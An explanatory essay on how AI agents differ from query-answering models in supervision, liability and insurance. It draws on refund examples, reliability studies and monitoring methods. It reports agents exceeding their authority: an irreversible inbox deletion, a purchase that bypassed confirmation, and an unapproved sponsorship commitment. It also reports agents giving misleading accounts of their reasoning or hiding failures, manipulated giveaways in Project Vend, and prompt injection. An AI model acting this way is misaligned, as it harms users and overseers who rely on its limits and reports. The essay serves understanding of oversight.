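# Query-Answering AI Models and Continuously Acting AI Agents: Supervision, Liability and Insurance

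## How does a model that answers queries differ from an agent that acts over time?

A query-answering model is a generative AI system that responds to a request with text, an image or computer code and takes no further action. The person who made the request decides what to do with the output. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out using tools, with limited human involvement. A tool is any software the system can operate, such as a web browser, a payment service or a customer database. The provider is the company that supplies the model or agent. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and gives it access to accounts and data.

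Supervision means watching, approving, correcting, stopping and reviewing what an AI system does. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm suffered by someone else. Insurance shifts the cost of an uncertain loss to an insurer in return for a premium. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a business with an agent may want insurance both for damage to its own data and operations and for claims by customers or strangers. Engineers, lawyers and insurers often claim that agents are harder to supervise and insure than models that only answer queries, but how far this is true depends on how the two differ.

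There is no settled definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own processes and use of tools. Because the first stresses delegation by the user and the second stresses control over method, a program could plausibly meet only one of them. Lassiter and Bent prefer to rate systems on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. These ratings suit researchers who compare systems, but contracts and insurance policies usually need a clear cutoff for what counts as an agent, especially now that insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI.

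### From a request to an output, and from an output to an action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produces text. The software first assembles a prompt, which is the whole text that goes to the model. It then converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens from these, bit by bit. With a query-answering model, the process ends when the software turns the new tokens back into text.

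An agent makes the same kind of model call inside a loop. An ordinary program, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, sends the model a prompt that includes a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to run one of the tools. If it requests a tool, the harness, not the model, runs it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model can then revise its plan based on the result. The loop stops when the model returns a final message. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens. The agent's trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results.

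Memory in this arrangement consists mostly of re-reading earlier text. As Bolin described it in January 2026, Codex sends the conversation so far with every call and substitutes a shorter version once the text grows too long. Other agents also save notes to files and load them in later sessions. The harness and the accounts behind the tools determine what the agent can access. One of the first items in a Codex prompt states which folders the agent may write to, what network access it has and when it must ask the user. Those limits cover only Codex's own command-line tool, so tools that outside parties connect have to enforce their own.

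An agent that "acts continuously" is nearly always taking a long series of discrete steps. This includes agents that never seem to switch off, such as OpenClaw, a personal agent mentioned in Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026). It runs on scheduled "heartbeats", in which a timer starts the loop at intervals. Most stretches of work were also short early this year. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a median of around 45 seconds from when its coding agent, Claude Code, starts on a user's message to when it stops. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A person or another program could intervene in the gap between any two steps, but with hundreds of steps in a row, few people will use many of these gaps.

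### One refund, handled twice

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $180 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop can use a query-answering model to help a clerk, or it can hand the case to an AI agent.

| Stage | Query-answering model | AI agent | Where a person can step in on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A clerk pastes the customer's message into the model | The message starts the agent's loop | Beforehand, by setting limits such as a $200 cap |
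| Facts | The clerk opens the account and checks the order | The agent reads the account and the refund policy | By watching the trace |
| Decision | The model drafts a reply; the clerk accepts, edits or discards it | The agent decides that the policy allows a refund | By reviewing the decision before payment |
| Payment | The clerk pays | The agent calls the payment service | At an approval prompt just before the call |
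| Records | The clerk updates the account and sends the reply | The agent marks the order as refunded and writes to the customer | Only afterwards, by reversing and apologising |

Suppose that in both versions the model misreads a 30-day refund window as 90 days, and the machine is two months old. In the clerk's version, the error is a sentence in a draft. It costs the shop nothing until the clerk sends the reply or pays the refund, and a clerk who knows the policy will delete it. In the agent's version, the shop first loses money when the payment call goes through, which may be a few seconds after the customer pressed "send". If the shop requires a person to approve every payment, that loss can't occur until someone approves the refund, even though the agent is otherwise the same.

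The plainest of several differences in the example is that one system produces an output and the other takes an action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, places this change between the second and third of five levels of permitted autonomy, where "failures become actions rather than advice". Anthropic (2026) makes the same point about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the system will read. A chatbot manipulated this way gives a bad answer, while an agent takes a bad action.

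An agent may also take many steps on a single instruction. Yao contrasts asking a model to draft an email, which the user reads before deciding whether to send it, with telling an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference, where the agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter card details and buy. Yao also retells a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the outreach but had never seen the step that committed him to pay. An agent that keeps running can also repeat an error. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a clerk who misreads one page places one bad order, while an agent places every order that the page influences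 until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent. Early errors can also affect later steps.

Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, point out that people have to read a chatbot's output to get any value from it, so using one involves some oversight. With an agent, much of the value comes from not having to read every step. Anthropic says in its reply to NIST, the US standards agency, that if a person has to approve each action, much of the efficiency gain disappears and the person might as well do the job. A shop that insists on approving every refund makes its agent safer but saves less by using it.

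Whether anyone can undo the result depends on the task. An action is irreversible if its effects cannot be undone, or can be undone only at a cost comparable to the harm. Zheng and colleagues treat a coding agent's change to a version-controlled repository as reversible, and commands to a chemical process as irreversible. Hayum and colleagues contrast draft emails with transfers of funds. A refund falls in between, because a shop that asks for its money back will sometimes get it.

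Anthropic's usage study has the best available numbers on how often agents take irreversible actions and how often humans are involved. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' systems, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. These figures are somewhat reassuring about ordinary agent activity, but a model classified the calls, all of them came from one provider, and nearly half were for software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. A more important limitation is that the percentages are shares of tool calls rather than of tasks. If an agent makes a hundred harmless look-ups and one irreversible payment in every task, only about 1% of its calls are irreversible, even though all of its tasks include an irreversible action.

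Finally, an agent's access tends to change over time, while a query-answering model's tends to stay the same. The model in the clerk's version works with whatever the clerk pastes in. In Codex, the user can change the approval mode or the permitted folders during a conversation, and outside tool servers can change the list of tools they offer while the agent is running. A deployer's accurate description of what an agent can access may therefore be wrong a week later.

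### Levels of agency and the test of lasting change

Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, organizes these differences for insurers along a continuum of agency with five levels. The refund desk could operate at any of them.

| Level in Zhu's scheme | What the system may do | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive system | Produce text, code or recommendations, with no authority beyond the exchange | Drafts the reply |
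| Tool-enabled copilot | Retrieve information and prepare actions; people approve material decisions | Fetches the order and fills in the refund form for the clerk to confirm |
| Autonomous digital agent | Carry out transactions, change files, contact outsiders | Pays the refund and updates the account |
| Multi-agent system | Divide a goal among several agents that delegate to one another | One agent checks for fraud, another pays, another writes to the customer |
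| Cyber-physical agent | Act on the physical world through robots, vehicles or control systems | A warehouse robot inspects the returned machine and scraps it |

Zhu's main distinction across this scale is between information risk, which arises from outputs and recommendations, and action risk, which arises where a system can carry out decisions that directly cause an insured loss. In the clerk's version of the refund, the shop bears information risk. Once the agent holds the payment credentials, the shop bears action risk as well.

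Zhu draws the boundary using a criterion from NIST, which is whether a system can make lasting changes to the world outside itself. The criterion comes from NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a request for public comment dated 8 January. NIST told respondents to address only systems whose actions affect external state, meaning "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It said it was not seeking advice on chatbots, or on systems that retrieve documents before answering, unless someone has set them up to act autonomously. This wording sets the scope of the consultation. It is not a legal definition, and it was Zhu, not NIST, who proposed it as a test for insurers. Elsewhere in the notice, NIST describes agents as having at least one generative model, scaffolding that gives the model tools, and the capacity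 to plan.

The consultation did show that the category means something to practitioners. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among commenters that agents present novel security threats, though people who answer a call about agent security are the most likely to think so. The criterion is useful mainly because an auditor can look up whether a system's credentials allow it to write to the payment ledger, which isn't possible for "autonomy" or "goal-directedness".

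### Four cases that strain the distinction

A chatbot that can look up a customer's order but cannot change it has tools and may run the same loop as an agent. NIST's consultation, as worded, does not cover it unless someone has set it up to act autonomously. Zhu does not consider such a system the main target of agent insurance but accepts that it can lead to privacy, professional-liability and media claims. A system that only reads data can still do serious harm if the wrong person sees the result. Anthropic had a model roughly estimate the risk of groups of similar tool calls on a scale from 1 to 10. Retrieving and displaying patient records, a read-only task, averaged 4.4, while deploying bug fixes to live web applications, which changes a running system, averaged 3.6.

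A chatbot can also cause loss when people rely on what it says. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) observes that a ceiling on the chatbot's permitted actions would not have applied, because it made a statement and not a transaction. The paper therefore proposes that companies, when they set limits, also count what customers will foreseeably do in reliance on a system's statements. The case also shows that the refund example, in which a clerk catches the error, describes only one way of using a query-answering model. If the shop puts the same model on its website, the last person to act is the customer, who doesn't know the policy and has every reason to trust the answer.

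A coding assistant that needs approval for each change seems to be the opposite case, since it is built as an agent but waits for a human before every action. Claude Code works this way by default. Anthropic found that new users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they supervise it differently, not that they have stopped supervising it. A user can move the assistant from Zhu's second level to the third by changing a setting, without any change to the model.

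Companion chatbots are harder to classify, because one may talk with a person for months and never touch an account, a file or a machine. Yao draws on the complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* for the leading example of "autonomous drift", one of several categories proposed for liability law. In the example, a companion's conversation drifts over extended use, without any instruction to do so, until it encourages a vulnerable user to harm themselves. Zhu places conversational chatbots at the first level. NIST excludes ordinary chatbots, so it is unlikely to count a change in a person's state of mind as a persistent change outside the system. Duration and action are therefore best treated as independent. Harm can build up over a long relationship in which the system only answers, and a test based on external state will miss it.

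Scripted office automation also acts without a human, and businesses have insured and audited it for decades. A script that refunds every return under $50 moves money with nobody watching, and if its rule is wrong, it can make a thousand wrong payments in a morning. Zhu notes that such software can create significant operational risk without counting as AI under every current definition. An agent differs from a script because it has discretion. A programmer can read the script's rule in advance and test it at $49 and $51, but an agent interprets its instructions afresh each time. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks for the deletion of "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", and the agent deletes both sets when the user meant only the overlap. The agent stays within its permissions, and no attacker or malfunction is involved.

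### Is the difference only one of degree?

These cases support an objection. If agency is a continuum, and one model can both draft replies and pay refunds, then "query-answering model" and "agent" may be two names for the same technology at different settings. Much of this is right. Zhu also describes agency as a continuum, Hayum and colleagues concede that the line blurs as developers add capabilities to chatbots, and Lassiter and Bent presuppose a continuum in their five dimensions.

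Several authors go further and reject any single scale. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate agency (what a system can do) from autonomy (how much it does without people). Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design choice independent of capability. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (a different Zhu), object to a single scale because a capable model may have no authority to act, while a weak one may hold broad credentials. They instead use three dimensions: delegated authority, persistence over time, and how directly actions affect live systems or the physical world. These dimensions describe the hard cases better than the five levels do. The companion chatbot scores high on persistence and low on authority, and the refund agent is the opposite.

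The objection is sound against sorting models into two bins, but it has much less force against sorting deployments. Autonomy comes in degrees, but whether the refund desk's system holds a working payment credential is a yes-or-no fact, as is whether a person must confirm a payment before it goes out. Hayum and colleagues write that security risk is "not an inherent property of the model", and that two agents on the same model can carry radically different risks. Zhu and Cai define the unit of analysis as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the operating environment and U the user or institution that delegates authority. Changing H, E or U changes the system, even if M stays the same. In *The New Frontier*, which approaches the question from insurance, Schneider and Szpruch similarly recommend governing the whole workflow, from data pipelines to prompts, as one unit.

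In ExxonMobil's framework, Zheng and colleagues assess what a system can do, then separately decide how much of that capability the company will permit, based on the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions, and who is accountable for them. They describe a data-engineering agent that scored high on capability but that the company deliberately held to a lower level of autonomy. The shop could likewise limit even the most capable model on the market to reading orders and paying refunds of up to $50 on its own, with a clerk handling anything larger.

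## Why is an agent harder to supervise?

A shop that lets an agent pay refunds of up to $50 has limited the cost of any one bad decision, but someone still has to notice the bad decisions. This is harder than checking a model's drafts, partly because of how agents work and partly because of how people behave when supervising them. Some of these difficulties also affect query-answering models.

### Small errors over many steps

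Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of making an error at every step, and an error at one step has no bearing on the others. The chance of completing *n* steps without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so:

Chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent that gets 99.5% of its steps right (*p* = 0.5%) has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a 200-step task (*n* = 200). To lower that chance to 5%, its error rate would have to fall to about one step in 3,900.

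Agents can correct some of their own mistakes. An agent that mistypes an order number will probably get an error message and try again. If 0.5% of steps contain an error and the agent repairs nine in ten of them, only 0.05% of steps leave an error behind. These rates are illustrative.

| Steps in the task | Chance of an error, no repair | Chance of a lasting error, nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
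| 20 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |

Repair helps a great deal, but an agent can only repair errors it recognises. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of their own confidence after each task with the results. Recent models were generally better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures on simulated customer-service tasks, but not noticeably better on general assistant tasks, where some of the newest were worse. Even an agent that recognises an error may be unable to reverse it, for example if it has paid the wrong customer and cannot get the money back.

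Real errors are neither independent nor equally likely. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and never go wrong, while the other half carry a 1% chance of error at each step. The average error rate per step is still 0.5%, but only about 43% of 200-step tasks contain an error, and the hard tasks contain two on average. When errors cluster like this, fewer tasks go wrong than the formula implies, but those that do contain more errors on average.

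Two hundred separate answers from a query-answering model, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, also carry a 63% chance of at least one error. But a clerk can check each answer before it takes effect, and a wrong answer to one customer does not change the reply to the next. An agent's error becomes part of the input to its next step. If the refund agent opens the wrong order at step 12, it will calculate the refund, update the ledger and write to the customer based on that order. A reviewer who looks only at the end result will find three wrong records that agree with one another.

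### When review comes too late

A reviewer can control an action only if there is time to notice a problem and respond before the action takes effect. If the action is irreversible, reviewing it afterwards only tells the reviewer what happened. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li describes how an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Li calls the act "autonomous, immediate, and irreversible", and adds that it was not straightforward to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. The news site 404 Media reported the deletion in February 2026 under a headline that described Yue as Meta's director of AI safety, so unfamiliarity with AI is an unlikely explanation.

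We can't tell from one incident how often such things happen, and irreversible actions were rare in Anthropic's sample of tool calls. But a complete log would not have been enough here, because if Yue had read it a minute after the deletion, she could only have found out what she had lost.

The deployer can often make time for review without changing the agent. If the shop holds every refund until the next morning, a clerk who reads the list at 8 a.m. can still cancel a bad one. A mail program that keeps deleted messages in a trash folder for 30 days also leaves time to recover them. But customers want their money promptly, and a delay only works if the agent cannot get around it. Rabanser and colleagues mention a purchase by Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, that bypassed the user's confirmation. An approval rule is therefore safer in the payment service, which can refuse to pay, than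 in the agent's instructions.

### Too many possible paths to test

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take, or all the ways it might fail, because people build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions. An agent that calls one of ten tools at each of twenty steps could follow 10^20 different sequences, even before counting what it might type into each tool. If they are right, a deployer can't rely on finding the dangerous behaviour in advance and supervising less afterwards.

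That number is less decisive than it looks, because nobody can list all the questions people might ask a chatbot either. An agent is harder to test in practice because its next step depends on how its surroundings respond. A tester of the refund agent has to simulate the ledger, the payment service and customers who change their story halfway through. Mitchell and colleagues say that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs substantially more than testing single answers, and that most deployers cannot afford reliable coverage.

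Testers can sample paths instead of trying every one. If an agent completes 3,000 independent trial tasks without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At 200 steps per task, such a trial takes 600,000 steps. The conclusion holds only for conditions like those in the trial, and small changes can matter. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled technical faults well, such as a tool timing out, but many remained sensitive to a rewording of the same request. The tests can also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

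### Losses spread over many small decisions

Sometimes there may be no single bad step for a supervisor to catch. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Project Vend, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in the company's office. Claude had to choose the stock, set prices and manage the inventory so as to make a profit. It found suppliers for specialty drinks that employees wanted, but by the end of the month the business had lost money. Claude had repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given employees steep discounts when they asked. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to contact Anthropic's security team when someone told it that it was a computer program.

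A shopkeeper could defend almost any one of those discounts as a way to please a regular customer. A supervisor who reviewed them one at a time might have approved them all, because the problem only becomes obvious when somebody adds up the month's discounts.

Anthropic repeated the experiment some months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO". Results improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the machine. Gardhouse and colleagues put the loss at over $1,000, while the *Journal* reported "hundreds of dollars" in its headline.

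The *Journal* trial is weaker evidence of hidden patterns than the first trial, because any reviewer would have blocked the free games console. It is better evidence about testing, because a system that had done well with one group of users did badly with another, who were perhaps keener to trick it. Harmful patterns also occur in systems that aren't agents, such as the companion chatbot whose conversation drifts over months. A shop has a fairly simple remedy, because it can check its weekly profit margin as well as individual sales. Finding a remedy is harder when nobody knows in advance which total to watch.

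### How oversight can wear down the overseer

Most of these remedies need a person who is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities people need to supervise them.

One argument is that an agent is harder to supervise because it produces plans, tool calls, results and long passages of reasoning faster than a person can read them. The supervisor is often also the user, who has to judge each step and keep the whole plan in mind while trying to get a job done. The agent also keeps stopping to ask for permission, and after enough requests people stop looking closely at what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes careful review even less likely. So does anchoring, since people who see a proposed decision before forming their own view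 are more likely to agree with it.

The damage may also be lasting, because people who no longer do a task themselves lose some of the skill they need to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire that skill. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less skill and awareness its operator keeps, so the operator is least prepared to intervene when intervention is most needed.

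Suppose a clerk at the online shop reviews 400 proposed refunds a day at one minute each, which takes six hours and forty minutes. If one refund in 200 is wrong, the clerk should refuse about two a day. If a better agent gets only one in 2,000 wrong, the clerk should refuse about one per five-day week. The work is just as tedious, but the clerk gets a tenth of the practice at spotting bad refunds.

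Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they present as a risk rather than something they have observed. Developers often use approvals and other user reactions to train and evaluate their systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training may favour agents that produce such summaries.

Their evidence comes from several kinds of system, and only some of it concerns agents.

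| Part of the argument | Evidence from people who supervise agents | Evidence from chatbots and other automation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | Users' own accounts of approving prompts from coding agents | Research on repeated alerts in clinical software |
| Automation bias and shortcuts | Experienced developers trust an agent's plan as a guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests | People accept wrong suggestions from decision aids, and take a chatbot's fluency or citations as signs of accuracy |
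| Loss of awareness | Developers become "cognitively distant" from code they must review | Older research on operators who are "out of the loop" |
| Loss of skill | Little direct evidence; mainly an inference | Studies of sustained AI use; initial evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model |

The evidence on agents is therefore strongest for short-term inattention among software developers and weakest for long-term loss of skill. It comes largely from interviews and personal accounts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and gives no figures for how often tired supervisors approve harmful actions. The habits that Anthropic found among experienced users of its coding agent could reflect complacency as well as a different way of supervising.

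One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions within a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

Vigilance can also decline without increasing harm. With the first agent, the clerk sees two bad refunds a day. A clerk who misses 10% of them lets through 0.2 a day, or one a week. The better agent proposes only 0.2 bad refunds a day, so even a clerk who approves everything lets through no more than before. Harm could still increase if the rare remaining errors are larger or harder to reverse, and Mitchell and colleagues think that people are least prepared for those rare cases. A deployer could measure vigilance by planting known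 errors among the agent's proposals and counting how many the supervisor catches. The result matters for law as well as for business, since the EU's AI Act relies on human oversight for high-risk systems.

### Longer tasks, and whether reliability keeps up

If better agents make fewer errors, progress might eventually solve much of the problem. The best-known measure of that progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was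 about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Zhu and Cai point out that a 27-hour horizon measures how long the work would take a person, and that a 50% success rate is lower than many uses require. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can safely run unattended for 27 hours. As a rough estimate from the error formula, if an agent were equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of human work, its horizon would fall from 27 hours at 50% success to just under nine hours at 80% and about 23 minutes at 99%.

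Those conversions are only illustrative, because difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

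The speed of improvement seems more certain than the exact time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time might still change if the harder tasks had stronger human testers, a bias that the analysis could not test.

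A sharper criticism is that ordinary work is messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters derive from METR's scale. For 1 September 2026, the derived horizon at 80% success is 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which makes those estimates about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the gaps narrow to 33 and 41 times. The derived horizons are extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured by METR, so the gap partly reflects the conversion. It is still large enough that a deployer should not use a benchmark horizon to decide how long an agent may work alone.

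METR also tested models on tasks that call for more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says that models designed new AI evaluations and that METR's researchers, who scored them, considered none useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This makes supervision harder because models are weakest on the kind of work where a reviewer has no simple test for a bad result.

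Longer tasks also require a lower error rate at each step. When *p* is small, the chance of a mistake in the error formula depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*. If deployers hand over tasks with twice as many steps, the error rate per step has to halve to keep the chance of an error per task the same. METR's results suggest that agents have achieved something like this on its tasks, but those results are based on a 50% success rate, which is low for a payment system.

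Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability more directly. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of the 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark. They divided reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to disturbances, predictability of failures and safety. They scored the consistency of results on a task as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails in all five. An agent that succeeds in three of the five scores only 0.04, because its supervisor can hardly predict the next result.

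Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and barely any on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways. On safety, the most recent models broke far fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, which is relevant to the online shop.

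These findings support the claim that an agent's remaining failures have not become much easier to anticipate. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The findings do not mean that agents fail as often as they did two years ago. Robustness, for example, is accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, so a model that improves from 50% to 90% in both conditions gets the same score, even though its supervisor has far fewer failures to deal with. The study also used only one harness per benchmark and had a language model judge the safety violations, and stronger models have come out since.

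Other assessments broadly agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) judged that even leading agents were still unreliable enough to pose risks and hamper deployment in many contexts. Trout and colleagues, who write for insurers, accept that agents have been getting more accurate and better aligned but conclude that their capability is growing faster than their reliability.

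### When an agent is easier to check

Often nobody competent checks a query-answering model's output before it is used, as the Air Canada case showed, although the comparison so far has assumed that somebody does. The company may never learn that a chatbot conversation went wrong. Some of the clearest evidence of overreliance that Mitchell and colleagues describe also concerns chatbots. A clerk who pastes 400 drafted replies a day into emails is as likely to tire as one who approves 400 refunds.

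An agent's actions can also be easier to check than free text. An agent making a structured tool call has to name an operation and fill in specific fields. Zhu and Cai explain that the service that receives the call can identify the caller, reject an invalid request and record what happened. They suggest that a narrow coding agent, whose work comes with tests and a line-by-line record of changes, may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that operates an account by looking at the screen and clicking.

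If a refund agent misreads a 30-day window as 90 days, an ordinary program can compare the purchase date with the request date and block the payment. The program doesn't need to interpret the customer's message and, unlike a human reviewer, isn't subject to fatigue. If a query-answering model makes the same mistake in a paragraph of advice, there is no date field to check, so someone who knows the policy has to read the paragraph.

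This advantage depends on whether a simple rule can capture what counts as a good result. The program can check whether a refund is late, but not whether the coffee machine arrived broken. Developers face the same limit when they assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. A record of an agent's actions may also leave out why it took them, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their reasoning or concealed failures. The reason hardly matters for a late refund, which can be stopped based on the dates alone, but it is what a supervisor most needs to know when Claude gave a discount because an employee talked it into one.

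## How are agents monitored, and what does each method miss?

To find out why Claude gave an employee a discount, a supervisor needs evidence that somebody has collected. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring uses a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Nearly all of that evidence is in the conversation when the system is a query-answering model, but an agent's is spread across its plan, tool calls, results and the accounts it has changed. Some of the agent's evidence is only useful if someone looks at it before the next step.

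### The baseline for query-answering models

Companies that run chatbots rely mainly on filters, samples and users to monitor them. A filter is a program, often a small model, that checks each request and each draft answer and blocks those that match a forbidden category, such as instructions for making a weapon. It adds a little delay and computation to every message. Because it usually checks one exchange at a time, it can miss a gradual shift in a conversation over months. It would also probably have passed the Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares, which was polite and on topic.

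In sampling, employees or another model read a selection of conversations afterwards. It catches common faults well but often misses rare ones. Suppose the online shop's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month, 20 of which misstate the refund policy. If an employee reads a random 1% of them, the sample has only about an 18% chance of including any of the 20. Sampling can, however, reveal problems that users don't complain about. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs or actions drifted from reality while the users rated those conversations favourably.

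The user is the last check. Chatbot providers warn that their systems make mistakes and advise people to verify important answers. This costs the provider almost nothing, but it leaves the checking to someone who may have asked because they didn't know the answer.

All three methods carry over to agents. Claude Code, for example, scans the web pages and files it reads for hidden instructions, much as a filter scans a chatbot's input. But checking text alone misses a lot once a system can act. A text filter will pass the message "Your refund is on its way" even if the agent sent the money to the wrong customer.

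### Before the agent starts

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 16 of whom used software agents several times a week. It describes four forms of oversight: setting limits and standing instructions in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The participants were also heavy users with generous resources, so people with less experience probably find supervision harder.

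The first safeguard is to limit what an agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default without network access and inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that usually confines it to the current project's files. Someone has to set up the sandbox, and it sometimes blocks legitimate work, but it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. It also determines which actions later checks will cover. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by OpenAI researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went ahead without approval, leaving 720 to review.

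Limits do not detect any harm that stays within them. If the refund agent may pay up to $50 at a time, a fraudster who finds the right wording could obtain a thousand refunds of $49, or $49,000, without breaking the rule. A daily ceiling of $2,000 would stop the agent after the fortieth refund, but honest customers would have to wait until the next day for theirs. The shop would not learn from either limit that the first forty refunds were fraudulent.

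Users also tend to loosen limits that get in their way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had the same kind of rule. OpenAI recommends rules that name one specific command, such as the command to run a project's tests.

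A person can also approve the agent's plan before it starts work, which takes a few minutes. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. This suggests that people exercise more judgement over plans than over permission prompts, though part of the difference may be that a plan contains more to disagree with.

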